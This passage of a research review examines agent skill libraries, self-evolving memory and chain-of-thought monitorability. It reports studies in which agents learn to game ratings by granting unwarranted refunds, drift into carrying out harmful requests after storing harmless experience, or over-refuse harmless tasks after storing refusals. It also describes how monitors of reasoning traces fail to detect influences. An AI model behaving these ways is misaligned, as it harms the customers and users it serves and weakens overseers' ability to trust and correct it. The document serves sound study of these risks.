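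They used two benchmarks. ThinkingBox-Bench contains customer and employee support requests in five businesses, including a bank, a car insurer and a hotel company. APEX-Agents contains professional work in investment banking, law and management consulting. GPT-5.4 first attempted every task ten times without skills, and then turned up to 50 of the resulting traces into a skill. It received one of three sets:

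- successes only, from tasks that it had passed at least eight times out of ten;
- a mixture of three successes and two failures per task, with the outcomes marked, from tasks that it had passed three to seven times;
- the same mixture with the outcomes hidden.

The researchers also compared two forms of skill. A workflow lists steps in order. An ontology describes the records, states and rules of a business without prescribing an order. The table shows the change in pass rate, in percentage points, from starting rates of 48.9% on ThinkingBox-Bench and 26.6% on APEX-Agents.

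| Traces | ThinkingBox, workflow | ThinkingBox, ontology | APEX, workflow | APEX, ontology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | +2.4 | −0.5 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| Mixture, outcomes marked | +3.8 | +2.9 | +0.4 | +1.5 |
| Mixture, outcomes hidden | +1.0 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.9 |

Five of the twelve changes are above zero at the 95% level, and in all five the model had seen the outcomes. Seeing them added 3.1 points on ThinkingBox-Bench (between 1.4 and 4.7, allowing for chance) and 0.3 on APEX-Agents, which could be due to chance. Even when the outcomes were hidden from the model, the test was easier than real use, because the researchers still used them to choose which tasks to draw on.

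Failed traces may have helped too, since the marked mixture of successful and failed traces scored 2.4 points higher on ThinkingBox-Bench than successful traces alone. But the two sets came from tasks of different difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the failed traces.

The averages don't show that performance fell at some businesses. The workflow from the marked mixture added 7.3 points at the bank and 7.1 at an online retailer. With outcomes hidden, the workflow for a consulting firm's helpdesk lowered performance by 3.6 points, and the ontology from successes alone lowered it by 4.4 at the hotel company.

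The result was reversed for car insurance, where the workflow made with hidden outcomes gained 7.0 points and the one made with marked outcomes gained only 3.7. In the traces that Kang and colleagues inspected, the workflow made with marked outcomes had turned a requirement specific to one state into a general rule. Like the faulty dice rule, it had lost a condition, and marking which traces had succeeded did not prevent the error.

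### How extraction distorts a lesson

*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) traced how such errors arise in agents that keep revising their own stored lessons while their weights stay fixed. The study tested three existing systems, which store lessons as short memories, as a skill document, or as general and task-specific guidance. The tasks included household chores in a text-only simulation, customer service, online shopping and other work on websites.

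The conditions were deliberately harsh. Each model worked through tasks it had already failed three times, and the system learned only from failures, without being told the outcome or the right answer. After each update, the agent retried the failed tasks that had prompted the update and often solved some of them. It improved little on new tasks, and some models got worse as lessons accumulated. A run of 800 household tasks gave the same result.

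The researchers then compared the stored lessons with the traces and sorted the errors into four kinds. The last column gives the lowest and highest share of updates containing each kind of error across 11 combinations of task set, model and system. One update could contain several kinds.

| Error | Example | Share of updates |
|---|---|---|
| False success: a step that contributed to the failure becomes good practice | Recommending an exhaustive search that used up all the agent's allowed steps | 20–44% |
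| Misattribution: the lesson blames the wrong cause or an invented one | Taking the filters on the wrong shopping page as proof of having reached the right one | 25–53% |
| Distortion: an observation loses its conditions or becomes too certain | "Go back before a new search" becomes "always go back from a results page" | 20–35% |
| Harmful guidance: a wrong judgment becomes an instruction that conflicts with the task | Giving up and passing on a customer's problem after three failed explanations, even when repairs remain | 23–43% |

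The faulty dice rule, "add the cases", would count as distortion. Misattribution was the most common error in customer service, where an attempt can fail for many reasons and the trace may not show why it did.

A stronger model made somewhat fewer of these errors. Under the system that stores guidance, GPT-5.6 Sol had lower error rates than the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B in 10 of 12 comparisons, but its rates still ranged from about 20% to 39%. They would probably be lower on easier tasks, since a model that has failed a task three times is unlikely to explain the failure well.

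PRODIGY learned most of its useful rules from failed plans, but it could prove why a plan had failed. A language model reading its own failed trace has to guess the cause, and the procedure it stores is based on that guess.

Zhao and colleagues removed every lesson they could not verify by hand and reran five of the set-ups. The agents solved slightly more of the tasks that had produced the lessons, but on new tasks, four of the five set-ups did no better than agents with no lessons. Many of the correct lessons were tied to particular steps in the original task. Telling the system about outcomes, or letting it go back and experiment after a failure, improved results on new tasks a little. Learning from successful traces improved them much more, which agrees with Jiang and colleagues' findings.

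A test that reruns only the original task would miss this weakness, because the procedure is best at repairing the failure it came from.

### Why a sound skill still fails

A skill can be correct and general and still not help, because the agent has to find it, decide to open it and adapt it to the task. Liu and colleagues measured how much each of these steps reduces the benefit of skills. They collected 34,198 public skills and ran the 84 SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions.

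| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Curated skills, agent decides what to load | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Curated skills mixed with others | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Agent searches the collection, curated skills included | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches the collection, curated skills removed | 38.4% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 20.5% |

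In the last search condition, which is what most users face, Claude kept 3 points of its 20-point gain. Qwen scored slightly lower than it did without skills, and a third model, Kimi K2.5, also scored lower.

Poor triggers account for some of the loss. Claude loaded all the curated skills in only 49% of runs when no other skills were available, and in 31% when others were mixed in. Retrieval adds to the loss. The best search method that Liu and colleagues tried put about 65% of the curated skills in its top five results.

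But loading and retrieval don't explain everything. Kimi opened at least one skill in 86% of runs with curated skills, far more often than Claude, and telling it to load them all didn't improve its results. In a separate test by Jiang and colleagues, as the number of available skills grew from 5 to 100, the share of opened skills that were the right ones fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but the pass rate stayed between 36% and 40%. Agents sometimes passed with a related skill and sometimes failed with the right one.

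Cheng and colleagues give an example of a skill that matched a task's subject but missed much of the work. The task was to put laboratory results into consistent units, and the skill that looked most relevant on the public platforms was a medical unit converter. The converter required the original units, which were missing from the task's data, so the agent had to infer them from whether each value was medically plausible. A skill ranked lower for relevance covered that step. Across 23 tasks, the researchers re-ranked the candidate skills by how many of the required operations each one supported. This raised the pass rate by 4 to 6 percentage points, but with 69 runs per model that is only three or four extra passes.

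Liu and colleagues got a clearer gain by having the agent attempt the task, judge its own attempt, and then rewrite the skills it had found. Claude's pass rate rose from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the curated skills. Without them, it went from 38.4% to 37.9%. Rewriting can adapt a skill that is roughly right, but it requires a full trial run each time.

The model may also be unable to carry out a sound method. One SkillsBench task is to schedule exams, and its skills favour integer programming, an exact but demanding technique. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed all three runs without the skills, at least once with a simpler trial-and-improvement search, but ran out of time in all three runs with them. It spent much of one of those runs debugging a faulty formulation. GPT-5.5 passed every run with the same skills, and when its solver stopped in one of them, it switched to a simpler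 method.

Cheng and colleagues report that on 32 of 87 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations of model and harness and hurt others. This is weaker evidence than it seems because each condition had only three runs. At that sample size, a task that an agent passes half the time with or without skills will show a gain in about a third of comparisons and a loss in another third. The exam case, with three passes against three timeouts, is better evidence.

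Finally, a skill's instructions can conflict with the local setting. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks with different skills and with none, and found 125 cases where Claude Opus 4.6 failed with one skill but passed with another or without any. In 86 of these cases, the agent got a required part of the work wrong or left it out. In 24 it put its work in the wrong place, and in 13 it worked in a different software environment from the one the tests used.

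In one case, a skill's example included settings for searching documents but none for choosing the language model. The task required both, and the agent built only what the example covered. In another, the agent had to add a file to an old copy of a spreadsheet library. It found the copy incompatible, installed a newer version elsewhere, and checked its work against that version, but the tests used the old copy.

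Only 2 of the 125 failures came from a misleading description, but triggers may still be unreliable, because a skill that the agent never opens cannot cause a failure of this kind. The 125 cases also don't show how often skills do harm, since the researchers went looking for failures. In 87 of them, the skill was compared with another skill, so those cases show only that one skill was worse than another, not that it was worse than using no skill.

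Dong and colleagues also found 182 cases in which the agent succeeded with or without the skill but used more tokens and more time with it, and at least one of the two more than doubled. The skill's length was the main cause in only 46 of these cases. The median public skill has about 1,200 tokens of instructions, which at GPT-6 Astra's prices cost 1.2 cents to load and about 6 cents more to keep in the prompt for another 50 steps. In 114 cases the agent did more work, most often by repeating tests or going through a checklist after it had already finished. A procedure's break-even calculation therefore has to include the uses in which the procedure is correct and relevant but unnecessary.

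## How does a mistaken procedure persist and spread?

A mistake in a procedure can persist after the procedure is deleted, because each use can leave behind a new example of the mistake. People also get stuck on familiar methods, and psychologists measured this effect long before anyone built libraries of procedures for language models.

### The water jars

In experiments published in 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water using three unmarked jars of known capacity. *Mind the Trap*, a study of mindfulness and rigid thinking, lists one such problem, in which the jars hold 23, 49 and 3 units and the target is 20. The long method is to fill the 49-unit jar, then pour from it to fill the 23-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20). The short method is to fill the 23-unit jar, then fill the 3-unit jar from it (23 − 3 = 20).

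Luchins first gave participants several practice problems that only the long method solves, such as measuring 100 units with jars of 21, 127 and 3. Many of them then kept using it on problems like the one above, while people who had not done the practice problems used the short method. Some of those who had practiced used the long method even when it gave the wrong amount. With jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a target of 6, for example, it gives 9.

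Luchins believed that one practice problem had as much effect as many. Crooks and McNeil tested this in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (2009) by giving 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems.

| Practice problems | Used the short method on both of the next two problems | Solved a problem that only the short method solves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
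| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

The six groups were small, so the individual percentages are rough, but the downward trend is clear. Practice made the method harder to abandon, but it also made people faster at using it. People given one practice problem took an average of 32 seconds on it, while those given 40 took an average of 18 seconds on the last one.

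In a 1950 abstract reproduced by Psychology Software Tools, Abraham and Edith Luchins described cases in which "the habit masters the individual" and reported that most of their attempts to prevent or weaken this effect had failed. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* reports that even people who think aloud while searching for a new solution keep starting water-jar problems with the wrong jar.

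Like the faulty dice rule, the long method is correct for the problems it came from but can fail on others. A language model with fixed weights doesn't form habits through practice as these students did, but it tends to copy the examples in its prompt. If an agent saves its own work as examples for later tasks, its past mistakes can affect its answers.

### Agents copy their own records

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that save each finished task with a record of what they did, and retrieve the most similar records when a new task arrives. The agents don't extract rules from these records, so the experiments show the effect of the records alone. One agent writes code to answer questions about hospital records (2,392 tasks), one plans the path of a self-driving car (2,000 tasks), and one identifies attacks from network traffic (1,200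 tasks). Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini.

The more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following, and they found the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Whether it helps or does harm depends on whether the stored record is correct.

Each agent began with 100 or 180 records. The researchers compared four policies for saving new ones. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right.

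| What the agent saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing, although the difference for network attacks was tiny. The strict check helped all three agents, but it used the correct answers, which an agent doesn't have in actual use. Xiong and colleagues meant the check to stand in for a human inspector.

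The driving agent shows the risk of using a model to decide which records to save, because the agent did worse with the model's choices than it would have done saving no new records. The model approved 981 new records and the strict check approved 998, so the two were about equally selective. But only 37% of the agent's 2,000 tasks, or about 740, succeeded under the model's policy, so at least 240 of the 981 approved records came from failed tasks.

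To isolate the effect of errors, the researchers reran the driving tests with the same retrieved records but replaced the agent's stored paths with correct ones. The agent performed worse with its own paths from the start. The gap widened over time when the agent saved everything or relied on the model's approval, and it closed when the agent used the strict check. After about 2,000 tasks, the agent did slightly better with the strictly checked records than with the correct paths, so the most accurate example isn't always the best one for a model.

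A calculation with invented figures shows how such a gap can grow. Suppose an agent working without records gets 10% of its problems wrong. With a correct record in the prompt it gets 5% wrong, and with a wrong record it gets 90% wrong because it usually copies the mistake. It saves every answer, and each round of problems draws on the records from the round before. If a share *p* of those records is wrong, then:

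new error rate = 0.9 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*)

The error rate rises from 10% to 13.5%, then 16.5%, then 19%, and eventually levels off at 33%. The records make the agent more than three times as likely to be wrong as it was without them, even though nine out of ten were correct at the start. If the agent followed wrong records less faithfully, and so got only 50% of the problems with wrong records wrong, the rate would settle at about 9%, slightly below the 10% without records.

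A check that removes half of the wrong records and keeps all the right ones would lower the 33% to 9%. So an imperfect check can be very useful, provided it catches the agent's mistakes. But a checker that shares the agent's misconception will approve the agent's most common errors.

### How a deleted rule comes back

An agent that also extracts rules from its records can recreate a rule that someone has deleted. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. With the faulty dice rule, it could happen as follows:

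1. The library contains "add the cases". The agent follows it to find the chance that two dice total 2 or 12 and gets 2/36, which is right. It also follows it to find the chance that at least one die shows a 5 and gets 12/36, which is wrong.
2. The system saves both traces.
3. Someone notices that the rule fails when cases overlap and deletes it. The traces stay in storage, and they may not mention the rule at all.
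4. Later, a model looks through the saved traces for useful lessons. It finds several solutions that work out the chance of each case and add them up, and it writes a new rule: "For either/or questions, calculate each chance separately and take the sum."
5. The agent follows the new rule, and the system saves more traces like the old ones.

The mistake is now back under a different name. Checking answers would help with the 12/36 trace, because a model told that the answer was wrong might extract a warning instead of the rule, but it would not help with the 2/36 trace, where the answer is right. A model could extract the faulty rule from a trace like that even if the library had never contained it, but such traces are more common when the library has contained the rule.

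Wang and colleagues break the process into the probability that the traces used for an extraction include some written with a faulty rule in the prompt, the probability that the model then writes a faulty rule, and the probability that the system stores it. With invented values of 30%, 40% and 50%, 6% of extractions (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5) would add a faulty rule with a faulty ancestor to the library.

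Reducing any of the three to zero stops this route. A developer could exclude every trace written under the deleted rule, but only if the system had recorded which rules were in the prompt for each trace. That record is part of a procedure's provenance. The formula covers one extraction at a time, and Wang and colleagues point out that it doesn't imply that errors must multiply over the long run.

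Their evidence that the loop occurs in practice is weak. They flagged a rule as suspect if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, rules extracted from traces with a flagged rule in the prompt were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points.

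Hard tasks could produce the same pattern without any inherited error. Rules that the agent retrieves mainly for hard tasks will look bad, and so will new rules that it extracts from those tasks and retrieves for similar ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. They do not report how many rules were in each group, and they say they have not checked the totals against the detailed logs. The association fits their explanation but doesn't establish it.

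A separate experiment measured the immediate effect of bad rules. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills on the same subject, one with a correct rule and one with an incorrect one. The open model Qwen3-Coder-Next then attempted 30 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. It solved 23% without skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. The incorrect rules lowered its score by only about one task, but it already failed more than three-quarters of the tasks without skills, so its score had little room to fall. The experiment did not continue long enough to show whether the bad runs would have produced new bad rules.

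### Discarding guidance after use

Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, in which the agent keeps its traces and their outcomes but never stores a rule. For each new task it retrieves up to five similar traces. It can use them as they are or have a model turn them into temporary guidance, which can be patterns or an overall plan from successful traces, or warnings from failed ones. It deletes the guidance after the task.

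The agent chooses among these four options based on how each one did on up to ten similar past tasks. A success that required an extra model call counts as 0.95 instead of 1, and options the agent has seldom tried get a bonus so that it keeps testing them.

The researchers tested the design with three open models on household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and simple science experiments (ScienceWorld). The agents worked through 50 training tasks in each of ten rounds. After each round, the researchers tested them on separate tasks without letting them save anything from the test. The table shows final success averaged over the nine combinations of model and task set.

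| What the agent kept | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules and other guidance extracted from traces | 49.0% |
| Both traces and extracted guidance | 49.3% |
| Traces | 53.5% |
| Traces, with guidance written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

Stored guidance was better than no memory in all nine combinations, so these results show only that libraries of rules helped less than the alternatives, not that they are harmful in general. Keeping both traces and guidance occasionally did worse than no memory. On the science tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 7.2% of the time with both and 9.4% with nothing. With both, it averaged only 1.15 model calls per task, compared with 5.25 with traces alone, so it seems to have abandoned tasks almost immediately. Wang and colleagues did not establish why.

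The last two columns show a more direct test of the effect of discarding guidance, which varied only whether the system discarded its guidance or saved it for later tasks. The gap between 53.5% and 59.9% does not measure this effect, because the agent with only traces neither wrote guidance nor chose among options.

| Model and task set | No memory | Guidance saved | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
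| Llama-4-Scout, household chores | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household chores | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding the guidance was better than saving it in all four cases. Llama lost the benefit of having a memory when it saved the guidance, while Qwen kept most of the benefit. A weaker model may write worse guidance or follow bad guidance more readily. But saved guidance also takes up prompt space that traces could use, which could lower performance even if every rule were correct. The test therefore doesn't establish that error reproduction made saving worse for these two models.

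The experiments also don't show that every way of maintaining a library fails. Wang and colleagues tested one method that regularly prunes low-scoring rules, and it beat the plain store of guidance in only one of six settings. But that method also wrote and retrieved its rules differently, so the pruning may not explain its weak results.

Screening new rules gave mixed results. In a separate shopping test with Qwen, GPT-5.5 assessed each rule before the system stored it, and success with the library of rules rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. When the researchers gave the screened rules to the agent that discards its guidance, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. They did not report how much results varied between runs of this test, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, it suggests that rules that improve a weak system can make a better one worse.

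An agent that discards its guidance has to write new guidance each time it needs some, so it loses the efficiency of extracting a procedure once and reusing it. Anti-Persistence still made slightly fewer model calls per task than the other designs (9.3 on average, compared with 9.5 for traces alone and 10.2 for stored guidance), partly because it sometimes used traces directly and sometimes finished in fewer steps. However, these counts don't account for prompt length, and whole traces are much longer than rules.

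The design also doesn't remove the loop completely, but a mistake can return only through the stored traces. If temporary guidance leads the agent to add overlapping cases, the system stores that trace, and a model may draw the same lesson from it when a similar question comes up.

### Harmless experience and harmful requests

So far the stored material has contained something wrong. Agents can also become less safe after storing lessons that are individually harmless.

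In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B with fixed weights, work on ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarise its strategies. The researchers then gave it harmful programming requests, with and without the summaries in its prompt. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the summaries and 54.4% with them. The share it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

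In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case included rated records of past interactions, which suggested a shortcut that had pleased earlier customers but would be wrong for the new one. In one medical case, the records favoured reassurance and breathing exercises, but the new patient had a gunshot wound. On average, the seven models took the unsafe option in 71.8% of cases with the records, and never without them. The researchers designed the cases to elicit this mistake, so the figure doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

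They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got worse. In the logs, they found that a few rounds earlier the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. Each test had only ten questions, so the timing is approximate. But the case shows how a single rewarded mistake can become a general policy, much as the students' first few jar problems set their method for the rest.

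Telling the models to treat the records as references and decide independently helped only partly. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the 40 written cases, the unsafe share fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on web tasks and simulated household tasks. The agents collected experience only from harmless tasks. When they built their memory in advance, they carried out harmful requests more often in all 21 combinations of model and test, with increases of 2 to 14 percentage points.

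A longer prompt can change a model's behaviour whatever it contains, so as a control the researchers replaced the stored experience with an equal length of extra standing instructions. The table shows the share of harmful web requests that five of the models carried out, this time with a memory that grew as they worked.

| Model | No experience | With harmless experience | Longer instructions instead |
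|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The longer instructions had little effect, so the increase came from the content of the experience. Retrieving more entries made the agents less safe, and their behaviour did not recover in runs of up to 800 steps.

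Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which a safe response had become unsafe. In most of them, the stored experience had supplied steps for completing a task, such as "open, then place", or a step that is usually harmless but was dangerous in that setting, such as lighting something. The agents had stored many examples of completing a task but none of declining one. In a minority of cases, the experience had only helped the agent format its actions correctly. Claude had the largest share of these on the household tasks, at 39%. This part of the increase in unsafe responses came from agents getting better at carrying out requests they were already willing to attempt.

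The researchers then added experience from 50 harmful tasks. When the agents stored successful completions of those tasks, their behaviour became even more harmful. When they stored refusals, the increase in harmful behaviour largely disappeared, but the agents did worse on harmless tasks because they refused some of those too. Agents can copy refusals as indiscriminately as any other procedure, so a stored refusal needs a trigger that distinguishes harmful requests from similar harmless ones.

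These experiments used benchmarks, and the April study used a model to judge safety. Both studies also tested models older than today's best. But the effect went in the same direction for every model in the April study, including the stronger ones, and the control makes prompt length an unlikely explanation.

### Why some libraries keep helping

Other libraries, such as the curated skills in *SkillsBench* and the largest collection of reasoning cards, have helped without any sign of this decline. Their makers drew on human contributors or problems with known answers, finished the libraries before testing began, and added nothing from the models' work during the tests. A faulty entry in such a library can cause many wrong answers, but it can't lead to more entries like it.

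*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a library can learn from its own use and keep improving. The paper first tests GPT-5.6 Sol on a sequence of software tasks with two existing systems that mostly add lessons without revising old ones. With either system, the model did better at first but later did worse than it did with no memory, so a study that stopped early would have reported a gain.

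The researchers' own system, Hippo, has the agent attempt each task eight times. A judge model looks for failures and for successes that came from bad reasoning. If it finds any, another model compares the attempts, writes a lesson, and states when to use it. Before storing the lesson, the system compares it with related entries, discards duplicates, and resolves conflicts by replacing old entries with ones that state their conditions more precisely.

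After 400 tasks, Hippo's success rate was 86% on the first 50 tasks and 82% on 50 tasks it had never seen. The better of the other two memory systems was 24 percentage points lower on the first set and 22 lower on the second. Hippo had kept 83 entries, while the other systems had kept 270 and 665.

One of its lessons came from eight attempts to create a private project on a software-development site and add two members to it. Only one succeeded. The lesson was that a link labelled "Invite team members and collaborators" leads to documentation, not to the page for adding members. On four similar tasks, the agent failed all eight attempts without the lesson and succeeded in all eight with it. A batch of mostly failed attempts can therefore produce a good lesson, at least when it includes a success to compare with the failures.

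Song and colleagues also tested variations of the design on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites.

| How the system built and updated its library | Success |
|---|---|
| No library | 64.2% |
| Separate summary of each attempt, old entries never changed | 61.3% |
| Comparison of attempts, old entries never changed | 70.1% |
| Comparison of attempts, entries rewritten repeatedly | 54.6% |
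| Hippo: comparison of attempts, old entries replaced when needed | 72.9% |

Comparing attempts made the largest difference. Repeated rewriting was worse than having no library, so revising entries more often does not necessarily improve them. A model may drop a condition each time it rewrites an entry.

Judging the reasoning as well as the answer also improved results. When the researchers replaced the judge with success or failure labels, the success rate fell by 1.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the website. In some cases, an agent answered "N/A" after an incomplete search, the benchmark marked the answer correct, and the system stored the incomplete search as good practice.

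Part of the benefit of such systems may come from the extra attempts they make. On four of the five websites, the model without a library succeeded in 64.3% of attempts, but when it tried each task eight times, it succeeded at least once on 73.6% of tasks. Hippo succeeded in about 72% of attempts on the same sites. The last two figures aren't directly comparable, because a user who runs eight attempts still has to recognise a good one, and Hippo could retry too. Song and colleagues argue that any system that learns from its own experience should have to beat simple retrying on an equal budget.

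Differences in how the libraries were built may explain the conflicting results. Libraries improve results when something other than the agent's judgment decides what goes in, such as the strict check in Xiong and colleagues' experiments or the reviewers of curated skills. They can also improve results when the system compares several attempts, states the conditions of each lesson and replaces old entries. They deteriorate when an agent adds whatever it has just done or concluded, especially if later tasks look much like earlier ones, because agents copy most closely in those cases.

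Even a strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ended up worse off with the two systems that mostly add entries. But some agents may largely ignore their libraries, since Song and colleagues cite experiments in which replacing stored lessons with meaningless symbols did not consistently lower success. In that case, the libraries would do little to help the agents or to spread mistakes.

It is unclear whether a carefully maintained library is better than none. Hippo outperformed systems that mostly add entries, and Anti-Persistence outperformed ordinary stored guidance, but neither study compared its design with the other's. Their main tests also measured only whether agents completed tasks, which could miss other changes in behavior. Shao and colleagues' coding agent came from a system known for solving software problems well, yet its refusals fell by almost half after it learned from solving them.

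## What does a reviewer lose when reasoning gets shorter?

A reviewer loses something when a trace gets shorter only if the missing text would have helped. Nobody can compare a model's computation with its trace step by step, so researchers test what an observer, usually another language model, can do with the trace. Tests of faithfulness often measure how much the trace helps the observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Tests of monitorability measure whether the observer can tell from the trace that a particular factor, such as a misleading hint, influenced the answer.

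### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked models to make simple judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. An observer saw the question, the answer and a second patient who differed in one or two details, and predicted what the model would say about the second patient. It made the prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the normalised simulatability gain:

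gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 60% to 72%, the gain is 0.12/0.40 = 30%, the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. The main tests used explanations written for users, but reasoning traces led to the same conclusions. A model's own explanation helped more than one by another model, even a stronger one. However, 5–15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

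A model's inconsistency limits the gain. Suppose an observer is right 60% of the time without the trace, and the model gives its most common answer on 90% of attempts. Even a perfect observer would then be right only 90% of the time, so the highest possible gain is 0.30/0.40 = 75%. If the model gives its most common answer on only 84% of attempts, the limit falls to 60%, even if the trace is as good as before.

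The score also depends on the observer. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how a program would sort texts into categories. Given only the category names, the models often predicted well by sorting the texts themselves, and explanations changed few of their predictions. A low gain may therefore mean that the observer made little use of a helpful explanation, and a person might get more from it.

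### Noticing an influence

To test monitorability, researchers add a misleading sentence to a question, such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer", and check whether the model chooses A more often. A monitor that reads only the trace then judges whether the sentence influenced the answer.

The scoring has to allow for the times when the model would have chosen A anyway. Suppose it chooses A on 20% of attempts without the sentence and 50% with it. The sentence then accounts for at least 30 of every 50 A answers, or 60%, so a good monitor should flag at least 60% of A answers. If it flags 45%, its detection score is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. The researchers multiply this by the share of uninfluenced answers the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. If that is 90%, the final score is 0.75 × 0.90, or about 0.68 out of 1. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero.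 The score, which comes from the earlier paper *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025), measures whether the monitor flagged enough A answers but can't show whether it flagged the right ones.

A monitor can also fail when it has all the information it needs. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked three OpenAI models to judge another model's analyses of 59 pieces of code for security flaws. The judges saw the code, the reasoning trace, the answer and the reference answer. Their majority verdict matched the human label 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time. All three approved an analysis that blamed an overflow on null characters inside a string, which is impossible because the functions involved all stop at the same null character.

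In a second test, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint that appealed to authority. A rule that looked only at the final answer did too, so the trace may have added nothing.

### Three ways to reward brevity

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, applied both kinds of test to models that had learned to reason briefly. They trained three small open models on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers and applied pressure on length in one of three ways:

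- ThinkPrune cuts off each attempt at a fixed number of tokens, so an answer that comes too late counts as wrong. Attempts that already fit the limit gain nothing by getting shorter.
- L1 puts a target in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", and reduces the reward for missing it in either direction. The researchers tested targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.
- GLP, or group length penalty, compares several attempts at the same problem. If three correct attempts take 1,000, 1,500 and 3,000 tokens, it adjusts their rewards by +0.5, +0.25 and −0.5, multiplied by a chosen weight. A wrong attempt never earns a bonus for being short.

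The table shows the simulatability gain for each model, averaged over the seven kinds of judgment that Mayne and colleagues used.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 32.7% | 38.4% |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6% | 29.0% | 38.5% |
| GLP | 33.1% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.3% |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3% | 26.4% | 20.3% |

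The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 trained versions. Among the exceptions, ThinkPrune shortened traces by 42% on Qwen3-8B and by 29% on Olmo3-7B without reducing the gain. GLP shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65%, to about 350 tokens, and the gain rose. Olmo3-7B with the 3,000-token target wrote nearly three times as many tokens, but its gain fell by 18 points.

Consistency explains most of the pattern. Across the 15 versions, changes in the gain correlated more strongly with changes in the models' consistency (0.87) than with changes in trace length (0.46). In eight of the 11 versions that lost faithfulness, more than half of the loss came from the lower limit that inconsistency imposes.

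Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes by a simple rule. It answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and its traces gave glucose as the deciding factor. After training with the 1,000-token target, it answered yes on 91% of attempts for diabetic glucose levels, about half for slightly raised levels, and a quarter for normal ones. A reviewer reading its traces would still have seen glucose given as the main risk. The gain on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8% because the model no longer reliably followed the rule in its traces.

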